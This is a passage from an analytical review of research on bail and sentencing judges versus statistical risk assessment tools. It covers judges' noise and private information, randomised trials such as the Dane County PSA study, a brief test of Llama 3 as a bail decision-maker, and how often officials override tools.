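Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions rather than the defendants' behavior. Using this model to choose whom to jail reduced crime more than the judges' own decisions did, even though the model had learned only from those decisions.

A model that predicts judges' decisions can use only recorded facts. It copies how judges usually treat people with a given record, including their habitual mistakes, but it leaves out both the unrecorded information judges had and the random variation in their decisions.

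Suppose a court hears the cases of 1,000 defendants. Based on their records, 700 have a 10% chance of missing a hearing and 300 have a 50% chance. The judge is inconsistent, and jails 200 people from the riskier group and 100 from the safer group. A model trained on these decisions will predict a higher chance of detention for people in the riskier group. If the model is then used to choose 300 people to jail, it will pick everyone in that group.

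| Decision-maker | Jailed | Missed hearings among the 700 released |
|---|---|---|
| Judge who departs from the rule at random | 300 | 110 |
| Judge who departs from it with some private information | 300 | 90 |
| Model of either judge | 300 | 70 |

The model does better than both judges, although the second judge has useful private information about the defendants. In the riskier group, 55% of the people whom the second judge jails would have missed a hearing, compared with 40% of those the judge releases. In the safer group, the figures are 20% and about 8%. The second judge still does worse than the model because the noise in the judge's decisions outweighs the benefit of this information.

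The New York result therefore reflects the net effect of judges' private information and noise. The judges' departures from their own usual practice made their decisions worse at preventing crime overall, which counts heavily against the idea that judges depart from it mainly because they know better. Their private information may still have had some value, and a court might gain from a judge's observations if it could separate them from the noise.

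Some of the harmful variation may also come from judges' consistent individual habits, such as always being unusually hard on young men. A model trained on many judges averages out these habits as well as random day-to-day variation, much as the majority vote of 20 online participants was more accurate than a single participant.

### How many judges make systematic mistakes

Rambachan developed a way to test, for each judge separately, whether any combination of private information and reasonable preferences could justify the judge's decisions.

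The test assumes that a judge who predicts accurately will release everyone whose risk is below some threshold and detain everyone above it. The threshold depends on how the judge weighs needless detention against missed hearings. Private information may move an individual defendant to the other side of the threshold, but the released people in every group must still be less risky on average than the detained people in every other group.

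Suppose that among defendants of the same race and age group, 45% of the released people in the riskiest tenth miss a hearing, and the comparison with lenient judges shows that at most 30% of the detained people in the safest tenth would have missed one. No threshold is consistent with these decisions. If the threshold is above 45%, the judge should have released the safe group's detainees. If it is below 30%, the judge should have jailed more of the risky group. If it is in between, the judge made both mistakes.

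Rambachan and Ludwig applied this test to the 25 judges who had heard the most cases, at least 5,000 each and 243,118 in total. They repeated it with different assumptions about which recorded facts could affect a judge's preferences. If race is one of those facts, for example, a judge can hold Black defendants to a stricter standard without failing the test.

| Facts that may affect preferences | Judges who fail the test | Judges who fail after correction for multiple tests |
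|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and felony charge | 56% | 32% |

The correction is needed because, at the usual 5% level, about one of 25 faultless judges would be expected to fail the test by chance. The headline result that at least 20% of judges, or 5 of these 25, make systematic mistakes comes from the lowest figure in the last column. The 20% is a share of judges, not a difference in accuracy, although Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* took it to mean that algorithms are 20% more accurate.

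When Rambachan and Ludwig treated missed hearings and new arrests as the same outcome, the share rose to 64%. When they treated missed hearings, non-violent crime and violent crime as separate outcomes that a judge might weigh differently, the share was again at least 20%. The higher figure seems to depend on assuming that judges consider a missed hearing as bad as an arrest.

The judges who failed did not respond enough to differences in risk. Their largest mistakes all involved defendants in the safest or riskiest fifth, and for most of these judges the largest one involved Black defendants. When Rambachan and Ludwig looked only at defendants in the middle of the risk range, every judge passed. A judge who ignores a tool's score is therefore most likely to make a mistake when the score is very high or very low.

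Replacing these judges entirely with a statistical rule did not always improve decisions. Rambachan and Ludwig found gains for most of the weights they gave to avoiding needless detention, but over a wide middle range of weights the rule did no better than the judges, or did worse. They made worst-case assumptions about outcomes that nobody had observed. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Rambachan's results clearly favoured the rule only when it replaced decisions where judges made systematic mistakes. One possible explanation is that judges have useful private information and use it well for ordinary defendants but not for extreme ones, though the study does not establish this.

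Passing the test is weak evidence of good judgement, because a judge could make many mistakes without producing a contradiction large enough to detect. The test also doesn't show why a judge fails it. A judge who tossed a coin for every defendant would jail safe people, release risky ones and seem to underreact to risk. Rambachan and Ludwig call the failures systematic because they affect recognisable groups of defendants, but inconsistent decisions could produce the same pattern as a fixed misconception.

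### Magistrates in Harris County

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied the inconsistency. It used 22,361 cases that 21 magistrates decided between 2020 and early 2025 in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. After a hearing, the magistrate either grants a personal bond, which is a promise to return with no upfront payment, or requires a secured bond, which the defendant has to pay for. The magistrates granted personal bonds in 17.5% of these cases.

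The easy cases are missing from the data. Most people arrested for misdemeanours in the county go free without a hearing, and Manchanda and colleagues also removed cases in which the magistrate had approved a release on paper.

For each magistrate, the researchers searched for small decision trees that predicted the decisions from recorded facts. A tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant is over 24 or has a pending case. Many trees may fit a magistrate's decisions almost equally well, so the researchers collected all those within 1% of the best and looked for cases that all of these trees got wrong.

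These unexplained cases made up 2% to 33% of each magistrate's decisions and about 18% of all decisions. The researchers removed them and fitted one tree to each magistrate's remaining cases. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the tree reproduced at least 85% of the decisions.

That figure overstates how well the trees fit, because the researchers had already removed the cases that didn't fit. For a magistrate with 18% unexplained cases, a tree that reproduces 85% of the remaining decisions accounts for about 70% of all decisions. Before those cases were removed, the best tree's accuracy ranged from 61% for one magistrate to 99% for another. Some magistrates seem to follow a simple rule, but no such rule is apparent in the data for others.

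The magistrates also received a report from the county's Pretrial Services that recommended whether to grant a personal bond. Manchanda and colleagues do not say whether a risk score contributed to the recommendation. Harris County is on APPR's list of places that use the PSA, so the magistrates' decisions may not have been unaided, and some of the regularity may come from a tool.

In the trees, age was an important factor for all 21 magistrates, the number of previous warrants for 19, and an arrest while on pretrial release for 15. COMPAS and the PSA use the same kinds of facts, but the magistrates differed in how much weight they gave them. For defendants aged 24 or under, the trees for two of the magistrates predicted opposite decisions in 94% of cases.

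### The unexplained cases

Manchanda and colleagues read the paperwork for 100 of the unexplained cases and found an explanation for every one. They sorted the explanations into three types:

- **Mistakes on the form.** In one case, the magistrate had ticked the boxes for both kinds of bond, and the database recorded the wrong one.
- **Facts from other places.** One defendant had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere, which the county's data did not show.
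- **Details of the incident.** Two men faced the same charge of assaulting a family member. One had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle and got a personal bond. The other had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their baby, and did not.

The paper calls all three types noise, and in the data they are. But only the first is a mistake, an error in the record of the decision, while the other two are private information.

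This evidence looks much more favourable to judges than the evidence from New York, but it is weaker. The researchers report no similar reading of cases that the trees did explain. Almost every hearing produces some distinctive detail, so those cases might contain just as many. The magistrates also wrote the explanations themselves, and people can give sensible reasons for decisions made on other grounds. The researchers do not report how many of the 100 cases were of each type.

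Above all, the study has no data on what the defendants did next. The man who had been in custody elsewhere may have had a good excuse for missing court and still missed his next hearing. A violent assault may be an excellent reason to protect the victim without helping much to predict whether the attacker will return to court. Manchanda and colleagues can show that magistrates used facts outside the data, but not that these facts improved their predictions.

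The researchers also compared similar cases, matched mainly on the offence, age and other important facts. The paper's introduction reports that the same magistrate decided similar cases alike 76% of the time, compared with about 55% for two different magistrates. The detailed results give only ranges, of 60% to 80% for most magistrates compared with their own decisions and about 50% to 60% for different magistrates.

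Manchanda and colleagues treat 50% agreement as the result of random guessing. But if two magistrates each granted personal bonds to a random 17.5% of defendants, they would agree 71% of the time, because both would usually refuse. The 76% is not much higher. The 55% is lower, which could mean that some magistrates grant bonds far more often than others or that the sample included more grants than usual. Manchanda and colleagues do not explain the lower figure.

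The 21-point gap between the two figures is more useful than either figure alone, because unrecorded differences between supposedly similar cases should affect both figures about equally. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from differences in how the magistrates decide. Some of it may come from their caseloads, because the mix of cases varied somewhat from one magistrate to another.

### Aims other than prediction

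All these studies infer what judges predicted from what they decided, which creates what Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the omitted payoff problem. A judge may think that a defendant will probably miss a hearing and still release them because the defendant would lose their job in detention. If the defendant then misses the hearing, a researcher who treats the release as a prediction that they would appear will record a mistake the judge didn't make.

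The objection is stronger in Texas than in New York. Texas magistrates have to consider the nature of the offence, the defendant's ability to pay and the future safety of the victim, so they are concerned with more than whether the defendant will miss a hearing. New York's law gave judges a much narrower task, which is one reason Kleinberg and colleagues chose to study bail there. They also found that their results held when they allowed for the possibility that judges might care about a defendant's job or marriage.

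Rambachan's test allows a judge's preferences to depend on some recorded facts, such as age, but not on private information. A single mother with no childcare, for example, is more likely than most to miss a hearing, and jailing her would do unusual harm. A judge who releases many such parents out of compassion could fail the test while predicting their behaviour perfectly. Rambachan and Ludwig acknowledge this and describe their results as a joint test of the judges' predictions and the assumption about preferences.

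The same applies to the model of the judges. It removes the noise in their decisions, but also any compassion based on unrecorded facts, and this looks like pure improvement if only missed hearings are counted. Compassion is a less convincing explanation for why strict judges jail additional people at every level of risk, including the lowest, when the law requires them to consider only risk.

One older study avoided the problem by asking judges for predictions. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe research by Gottfredson (1999), in which judges in Essex County, New Jersey, recorded in 1977 and 1978 how likely they thought 960 defendants were to reoffend. Twenty years later, the correlation between the predictions and what happened was only about 0.2. The sentences may have affected the outcomes, but a wish to punish or show mercy can't explain the poor predictions, because the judges made them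 separately from their decisions.

### Noise and the error correlation

Some influences on judges have nothing to do with the case. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite a study in which Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6% longer after Louisiana State University's football team unexpectedly lost. In another, immigration judges were 7% less likely to rule in an applicant's favour when it was 10 degrees hotter outside. Risk assessment tools don't use football results or the weather as inputs, so mistakes of this kind reduce the overlap between a judge's errors and a tool's.

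The example of 1,000 hypothetical defendants shows how large the reduction can be. Suppose a tool rates the 300 people with bad records as high risk and the other 700 as low risk, and each detention counts as a prediction that the defendant would miss a hearing.

| Judge | Errors | Error correlation with the tool | Disagreements in which the judge is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always jails the people with bad records | 220 | 1 | None arise |
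| Departs from that rule at random | 300 | 0.50 | 60 of 200 |
| Departs from it with some private information | 260 | 0.46 | 80 of 200 |

Noise alone halves the error correlation, and adding private information barely changes it.

The New York evidence suggests that noise accounts for much of the difference between judges and a statistical model. To that extent, a court has no reason to expect judges to catch a tool's mistakes just because the error correlation is low. Court records also allow only half of the test for added information. In the example, they would show that 40% of the high-risk people whom the better-informed judge releases miss a hearing. Researchers could only estimate a range for the share of jailed high-risk people who would miss one if released, which is 55% in the example.

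## Randomised studies of people who see the score

Most officials who use a risk assessment tool see its score before they decide. A judge who reads a high score may notice a danger they had missed, or may jail someone they would rightly have released. Researchers study which happens more often by showing people the score in some randomly chosen cases and withholding it in the others.

### When people give way to the score

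How well people use a score depends on how often they are right when the tool is right and how often they are right when it is wrong. Overall accuracy combines these two rates, so large changes in them can offset each other and leave it almost the same.

In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the human and the tool are each 70% accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. They disagree on 294 cases, and each is right in half of them. Suppose the human now sees the score and adopts the tool's answer in a third of the disagreements, regardless of which is right. This corrects 49 of the human's mistakes but introduces 49 new ones. A more discerning human adopts the tool's answer in two thirds of the disagreements when the tool is right and in one third when it is wrong.

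| | Has not seen the score | Gives way at random | Gives way more when the tool is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human right when the tool is right | 79% | 86% | 93% |
| Human right when the tool is wrong | 49% | 33% | 33% |
| Human right overall | 70% | 70% | 74.9% |
| Joint errors | 153 | 202 | 202 |
| Error correlation | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.64 |

Both humans who see the score share more errors with the tool than before, and the more discerning one has the highest error correlation of all. A rise in shared errors is therefore a normal result of taking advice, and is harmful only if people defer to the tool too often when it is wrong.

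### Laboratory studies

In the laboratory, researchers know every outcome and can change the score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) summarises the earlier research, which found that people who receive a machine's predictions may improve but still do worse than the predictions alone, and may use the predictions in ways that widen racial gaps.

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked people on Mechanical Turk to estimate the risk that defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial, and showed some of them a tool's estimate. Those who saw it still predicted less accurately than the tool, so they would have done better by copying it. They were also poor at judging how accurate they and the tool were. Seeing the score led to higher estimates for Black defendants and lower ones for white defendants.

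People may also largely ignore the score. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, gave lay participants cases from the COMPAS data and varied whether they saw the tool's advice. The advice had a small effect, mostly making participants more likely to predict that the defendant would not reoffend. Participants did not follow the advice more often when they learned the true outcome after each case or could earn money for correct predictions, but they did when they were paid to follow it.

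Vaccaro and Waldo (2019), in *The Effects of Mixing Machine Learning and Human Judgment*, changed the scores that participants saw but kept the facts about the defendants the same. Participants who saw lower scores gave lower estimates of risk, so they were moving their estimates towards the altered scores.

All these participants were lay people. *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) tested crowd workers as well as students and practitioners of data science, criminology and social work. Some of the practitioners used RisCanvi, the Catalan prison system's risk assessment tool, in their jobs. Participants predicted whether a released prisoner would return to prison for a new crime within two years, with and without the help of a machine-learning version of RisCanvi. Every group was more accurate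 with the tool's help, but the gains were clearer among the students and practitioners than among the crowd workers. This is some reason to doubt that results from Mechanical Turk apply directly to probation or prison staff.

### Own prediction first, or score first

People who see the score first might adjust too little from it, which psychologists call anchoring. Asking for their own prediction first might prevent this. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, the 2021 study in which lay people often predicted rearrest even when they estimated its probability at well below 50%, also tested whether the order matters.

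*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reuses the 2021 study's data and describes its design. The 531 participants each read 40 short profiles of people sentenced in Pennsylvania and predicted whether each person would be rearrested. Some saw the tool's prediction at the start, while others made their own first and could revise it after seeing the tool's. The 2021 study concluded that participants did not anchor on the tool's predictions, so the order seems to have made little difference.

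This does not contradict Vaccaro and Waldo, because one experiment varied when people saw the score and the other varied the score itself. Someone who predicts before seeing a misleading score and then revises the prediction can end up just as close to the score as someone who saw it first.

Recording people's own predictions before showing them the score is still useful for research, because it gives two answers from the same person about the same case. Researchers can then count how often people abandon right answers and how often they abandon wrong ones. If people see the score first, researchers can only compare group averages.

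Participants in the 2021 study assessed most profiles in less than ten seconds, which left little time for anchoring or careful thought. The tool was right on only 67% of the 1,983 profiles that *Beyond AI advice* analysed, close to the accuracy of COMPAS in Broward County.

Participants in most of these experiments, like the people who predicted without a score, had few or no facts that the tool lacked. This makes the experiments a poor test of whether a judge can catch the tool's mistakes by learning something new in court, though they are still a good test of how people respond to advice.

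### Scores that are miscalculated

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied officials who did have additional facts. These were call workers at the child-welfare hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide whether to investigate reports of neglect or abuse. A tool gives each report a score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child will need placement outside the home scores 18 or more, a supervisor must approve any decision not to investigate.

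After introducing the tool, the county discovered a software fault. Some database queries wrongly returned zero, so the tool calculated some scores from incorrect data. Most of the displayed scores were still correct or nearly correct, but others were wrong enough to change whether the supervisor's approval was needed.

Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed approval to override it. They could do this without knowing the tool was faulty, because they had heard the call and could look up the family's records. For example, a low score would look suspicious if the tool counted no earlier reports about a family but the worker could see several.

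The study was not a randomised experiment, so the cases with faulty scores may have differed from the others in ways that also affected workers' decisions. Its faulty scores were also wrong in a different sense from those in most of the studies here. A miscalculated score is already wrong when the worker sees it, and someone with the records can find the error. When a man with a correctly calculated low-risk score reoffends six months later, there may have been no error to find when he was scored.

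De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite research on Maryland judges who received sentence recommendations that sometimes contained calculation errors. For violent offences, the judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient but discount those that were mistakenly severe. If bail judges behaved the same way, they would correct some of a tool's false positives but accept its false negatives.

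### The trial in Dane County

A randomised trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, provides the most direct evidence from a court. At a defendant's first hearing, the judge chooses between a signature bond, which requires no payment, and cash bail, which the defendant must deposit to go free. The trial randomly assigned whether the judge received the PSA report in each case. A computer system calculated the PSA in every case, so researchers know what it recommended even when the judge never saw it.

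Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed the trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, published as a preprint in 2024 and in the journal PNAS in 2025. The trial assigned cases from mid-2017 to 2019, with two years of follow-up for half the sample. The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, around 40% of the cases in the trial, and the researchers describe the results as interim. Imai (2025), one of the researchers, added details in a talk of the same title.

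The report gives the PSA's two scores and violence flag, along with an overall recommendation based on the county's own table. Suppose police arrest a 21-year-old man for a non-violent offence. He has a pending charge, one earlier misdemeanour conviction and one missed hearing last year. Under the weights Imai lists, the pending charge adds three points towards the score for new crime, his age adds two, and the conviction and the missed hearing add one each. The total of seven points converts to a score of 5. If the prosecutor dropped the pending charge that morning, the correct total is four and the score should be 3.

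A Dane County judge may well learn this. According to Imai, the judge may also have a police officer's affidavit about the arrest, and the defence lawyer may describe the defendant's family and job. The judges therefore had the private information that most laboratory participants lacked.

### Judges moved towards the PSA

The counts in Ben-Michael and colleagues' tables for the two groups show that the judge's decisions changed when the PSA report was available.

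| PSA recommendation | Judge without the PSA set cash bail | Judge with the PSA set cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

The PSA changed which defendants had to pay bail without making the judge harsher or more lenient overall. The judge agreed with it in 69.9% of cases without seeing it and 75.5% after seeing it. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this difference of 5.6 percentage points, which has a standard error of 2.0. Disagreements fell by nearly a fifth.

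Even with the PSA report, the judge departed from the recommendation in about a quarter of cases, usually to be more lenient. In 162 cases, the judge chose a signature bond when the PSA recommended cash bail, compared with 70 cases of the reverse.

### The effect on errors

To decide whether these changes were improvements, Ben-Michael and colleagues treat cash bail as a prediction of misconduct. A false negative is a signature bond for someone who then misses a hearing or commits a new crime. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would have done neither on a signature bond.

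Selective labels hide the false positives. Some people given cash bail pay it and go free, but their behaviour then may differ from what they would have done on a signature bond. The random assignment makes it possible to compare the two groups anyway. For new crime, the steps are as follows, using the counts that Imai gives:

1. Without the PSA, 211 of 943 people received a signature bond and committed a new crime (22.4%). With it, the figure was 202 of 948 (21.3%). False negatives therefore fell by 1.1 percentage points.
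2. Without the PSA, 494 people received a signature bond and committed no new crime (52.4%). With it, the figure was 503 (53.1%). Correct releases therefore rose by 0.7 points.
3. Everyone who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond either receives one (a correct release) or gets cash bail (a false positive).
4. Chance decided which cases came with a PSA report, so the two groups should contain the same share of such people. If correct releases rose by 0.7 points, false positives must have fallen by 0.7 points.
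5. Total errors therefore fell by about 1.7 points.

The method gives the difference in error rates between the groups, but not the rate for either group. It also requires that defendants not know whether the judge has the PSA, because hearing about a high score in court might change how they behave.

The next table gives the same calculation for all three outcomes, with a 95% confidence interval for the change in total errors. These are simple differences between the groups, calculated from Imai's counts.

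| Outcome | Change in false negatives | Change in false positives | Change in all errors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed hearing | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.8 | −6.6 to +8.1 |
| New crime | −1.1 | −0.7 | −1.7 | −9.0 to +5.5 |
| New violent crime | +0.8 | +1.2 | +2.0 | −3.0 to +7.0 |

Ben-Michael and colleagues adjust for defendants' characteristics and also find that the PSA did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. (Their article reports that 25% of people committed a new crime, whereas the figure from Imai's counts is 28%.) They call their estimates relatively precise, but the simple differences are imprecise enough that the PSA could have prevented nine errors in every 100 cases or caused five. Finding no significant effect in a sample of this size does not show that the PSA has no effect.

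The result for violent crime needs particular care because only 109 of the 1,891 people committed a new violent crime. Almost every decision to set cash bail therefore counts as an error on this measure, even if the judge set it because the defendant seemed likely to miss court.

### Shared errors in the trial

The trial can also help answer whether seeing the score makes a judge's errors more like the tool's. The formula that links disagreement to joint errors applies here, because cash bail and signature bonds are a yes-or-no choice. The PSA's own error rate should be the same in both groups, so:

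change in joint errors = (fall in disagreement + change in the judge's error rate) / 2

If the judge's error rate did not change, the 5.6-point fall in disagreement means joint errors rose by 2.8 per 100 cases. The judge would have corrected 2.8 fewer of the PSA's mistakes and made 2.8 fewer mistakes that the PSA avoided. The person in the first table who gives way to the tool at random shows the same pattern.

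If errors about new crime fell by 1.7 points, as estimated, joint errors rose by about 2 in every 100 cases. For joint errors to stay level or fall, the judge's error rate would have had to drop by at least 5.6 points, with nearly all the extra agreement on correct decisions. A rise in joint errors is more likely, but it is not established, because the confidence interval does not rule out a 5.6-point drop.

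A more direct test is to look separately at the cases in which the PSA recommended cash bail. The judge gave fewer signature bonds in these cases when shown the recommendation. If the judge had followed the recommendation selectively, the people who lost a signature bond would mostly have been those who would have gone on to commit a crime, and false negatives would have fallen more than correct releases. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant evidence of such selectivity, either in these cases or in those in which the PSA recommended a signature bond. The judge had information that the PSA did not use, but the trial does not show that this information helped the judge decide when to reject the recommendation.

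### An earlier analysis of the trial

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had already analysed a slightly earlier version of the data in *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making*. They considered what each person would do under either decision, as Ben-Michael and colleagues explain, and divided people into three types:

- **Safe:** would stay out of trouble whatever the judge decided.
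- **Preventable:** would get into trouble only after the more lenient decision.
- **Risky:** would get into trouble either way.

They then estimated how the PSA affected the judge's decisions for each type. It had little overall effect. There was only suggestive evidence that the judge became more lenient towards women and stricter with risky men. The PSA had little effect on racial differences in the judge's decisions.

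The earlier analysis needs stronger assumptions than the later one because nobody can observe what the same person would do under both decisions. But it separates people whom cash bail would stop from those it would not. The later analysis counts cash bail for a risky person as correct even when it prevents nothing. Such cases could be common, since 110 of the 481 people given cash bail in Imai's counts committed a new crime anyway.

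### The PSA without a judge

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked what would happen if the court automatically followed the PSA's recommendations. No case in the trial was decided this way, but the data still narrow the range of possible answers.

The judge decided 943 cases without the PSA. In 659 of them, the judge and the PSA chose the same thing, so they were right or wrong together and these cases don't affect the difference in their errors. In another 195, the judge gave a signature bond although the PSA recommended cash bail, and court records show what these people did on that bond. If, for example, 60 of them committed a new crime, the PSA would have been wrong about 135 people and the judge about 60, a difference of 75 errors in the judge's favour.

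In the remaining 89 cases, the judge set cash bail although the PSA recommended a signature bond, and nobody knows how many of these people would have committed crimes on a signature bond. If none would have, the judge was wrong in all 89 cases, and the PSA would have made 14 fewer errors than the judge overall. If all would have, the PSA was wrong in all 89, and it would have made 164 more errors than the judge overall.

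The cases in which the judge saw the PSA help narrow this range. In those cases, the judge gave signature bonds to a larger share of the people for whom the PSA recommended them, so fewer outcomes are missing. Because cases were assigned at random, the researchers can apply what they learn from one group to the other.

In the real data, the PSA alone would produce substantially more false positives for new crime than the judge. The difference in false negatives was generally not significant. The PSA's total error rate was significantly higher than the judge's for non-white arrestees, but the comparison was unclear for white arrestees and for women.

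For new crime in the full sample, the judge was clearly better than the PSA alone only if an unnecessary cash bail counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues' summary that the PSA alone is less accurate than human decisions is therefore too strong for this outcome if both kinds of error count equally. In the preprint, the threshold was 1.63 for missed hearings and 0.35 for violent crime. The preprint's introduction also reports a significantly higher total error rate for the PSA alone on missed hearings, but its detailed results do not, and the threshold of 1.63 supports the detailed results. The PSA alone was never clearly better, even when one kind of error counted 100 times as much as the other.

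Much of the PSA's harshness may come from its cut-off. It recommended cash bail in 679 of the 1,891 cases (36%), while the judge set it in about 25%. Setting cash bail that much more often would tend to produce more false positives, even if the PSA ranked defendants as well as the judge did. The county could change its table to recommend cash bail less often. The trial is therefore much stronger evidence against following this table automatically than against the PSA's ability to rank defendants by risk.

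Judges also have aims other than prediction, which complicates this comparison, as it does in studies of court records. These aims matter less when comparing the judge's decisions with and without the PSA, because the judge had the same aims in both groups.

### A language model in place of the PSA

The method works for any rule that produces a recommendation for every case, so Ben-Michael and colleagues also applied it to Llama 3, a general-purpose language model released by Meta in 2024. They told the model to act as a Dane County judge, gave it the information used to calculate each arrestee's PSA and asked it to choose between release and cash bail.

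Llama 3 would also have produced substantially more false positives than the judge, overall and in every subgroup by race and sex. The difference in false negatives was again generally not significant.

This comparison covers one model and one set of instructions. The researchers told the model to set cash bail if the risks were "too high" but did not say how high that was, so its harshness may again be due to the cut-off. The model also had no access to the affidavit or the defence lawyer's arguments. A newer model with the whole file could do better or worse, and this test gives little indication of which.

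### Showing the PSA only in some cases

Seeing the PSA might help a judge in some cases and mislead them in others, with little effect on average. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for a way to use the PSA's scores to decide when to show judges the report, so that they would see it only where it reduced errors about new crime. They allowed only rules that switched at most once between showing and withholding the report as the scores rose.

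The best rule was to show the judge the PSA only when the person had the violence flag and relatively high scores for both missing court and committing a new crime. Only 303 of the 1,891 people had the flag. The rule would reduce the judge's error rate by one percentage point compared with never showing the PSA.

They also looked for cases in which the judge should simply follow the PSA. The result was similar, but the gain was even smaller, at 0.4 points. They were deliberately cautious in this second search, assuming the worst about the missing outcomes and choosing the PSA over the judge only if it would still do better. They may therefore have rejected cases in which following the PSA would have helped.

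The first rule fits Rambachan and Ludwig's finding that judges in New York City made their largest mistakes about people at the extremes of risk. Judges who see a very high score may recognise a risk they would otherwise underestimate. But the Dane County rule doesn't use very low scores in a similar way, and a gain of one percentage point is small compared with the uncertainty in the trial's other results.

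### Beyond one county

Dane County's judges and defendants may not be typical. Wisconsin has no commercial bail bond industry, so defendants who cannot afford cash bail cannot turn to a bondsman. Judges elsewhere also use different tables to turn PSA scores into recommendations. A court with harsher judges or a more lenient table could get quite different results from the same tool.

The trial may also understate the PSA's effect. The same judge decided cases with and without the report, and could have learned from the reports how much weight the PSA gives to a pending charge or a missed hearing. If the judge then applied this to the cases without a report, the two groups would look more alike. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that the PSA in one case does not affect decisions in later ones. They limited the data to first arrests to make this more plausible, and cite evidence from the 2023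 analysis that is consistent with it. This keeps the judge's memory of a defendant's earlier score from affecting the results, but the judge could still have learned how the tool works.

If the full trial has about 4,700 cases, adding data from the remaining ones would narrow the 95% interval for the simple difference in errors about new crime from about 7 points either side of the estimate to between 4 and 5. That would be enough to detect a large benefit or harm, but the trial could still miss a reduction of two errors per 100 cases.

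Evidence from other places does not suggest that the Dane County study missed a large effect. In a 2026 review, mainly of research published up to 2025, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk assessment tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They also note that judges often override the tools, and that there is little evidence on when overrides make decisions better or worse.

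## What happens when officials override the tool

An override can correct a tool's mistake or replace a correct recommendation with a wrong one. Officials override tools often. The judge in the Dane County trial departed from the PSA's recommendation in about a quarter of cases even after seeing the report. The table adds rates from three other studies: Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, on bail; Stevenson and Doleac (2019), *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, on sentencing; and De-Arteaga and colleagues, on calls to a child-welfare hotline.

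| Setting | Tool's recommendation | Share of these cases in which officials did otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Bail in a mid-Atlantic city | Release | 12% |
| Bail in a mid-Atlantic city | Detain | 54% |
| Sentencing in Virginia | An alternative to jail or prison | More than half |
| Child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County | Investigate | 34% |

An override rate doesn't show whether officials override the right cases. For that, researchers need something to compare the overrides with.

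### What an override has to beat

Suppose a tool rates 800 of 1,000 defendants low risk and the other 200 high risk. If released, 10% of the low-risk group and 30% of the high-risk group would miss a hearing or commit a crime. A court that follows the tool releases the 800 low-risk defendants, and 80 of them miss a hearing or commit a crime.

Suppose a judge overrides the tool 200 times, detaining 100 of the low-risk people and releasing 100 of the high-risk people. The court still releases 800 people, so any change in the amount of trouble comes from which people the judge swapped.

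| Judge's overrides | Low-risk people detained who would have got into trouble | High-risk people released who get into trouble | Total trouble among the 800 released |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 80 |
| Made at random | 10 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 100 |
| Made with a little useful information | 15 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 85 |
| Made with good information | 25 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 70 |
| Made on misleading grounds | 5 of 100 | 42 of 100 | 117 |

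Random overrides do harm because they detain people from a safer group and release people from a more dangerous one. A judge who does better than random overrides knows something that the tool's rating leaves out. The judge with a little useful information beats random overrides by 15 cases, yet the court would still do better by following the tool. Overrides improve on the tool only if the low-risk people whom the judge detains are more dangerous than the high-risk people whom the judge releases.

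The judge who acts on misleading grounds does worse than even ignoring the tool and releasing 800 people at random, which would lead to 112 cases of trouble.

Counting how many overrides turn out to be right is a poor substitute for these comparisons. In the example, 70 of the 100 high-risk people released at random would stay out of trouble, so 70% of random lenient overrides would look like corrections of the tool, compared with only 10% of random harsh overrides. A judge could therefore seem good at catching the tool's false positives just by being lenient.

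In probation, an override usually changes how closely an officer supervises someone, rather than whether the person is free. Researchers can therefore observe an outcome for everyone and compare the AUC of the tool's risk levels with that of the final levels. Suppose a tool rates 100 probationers low risk, of whom 10 reoffend, and another 100 high risk, of whom 40 reoffend. Its AUC is 0.70. If officers then move 20 random people from low to high, the AUC falls to 0.66. Moving people up raises the AUC only if more than 25% of them reoffend, the rate for the whole caseload. Closer supervision may still distort the comparison by preventing some offences and revealing others.

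### Bail judges who override

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. They do not name the city, but it was one of the first in the United States to adopt a pretrial tool. The tool gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. It recommends detention for anyone with the highest new-arrest score, about 16% of defendants, and release for everyone else, often with regular check-ins. Judges overrode 18% of all recommendations.

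These judges had less private information than the Dane County judge. They generally decided before the hearing, based on a written report. Hearings lasted less than five minutes, the prosecutor was almost never there, and public defenders said little of substance. The judges' private information was mostly details in the report that the tool did not use, such as the defendant's address, a fuller description of the charge and comments from a pretrial services officer.

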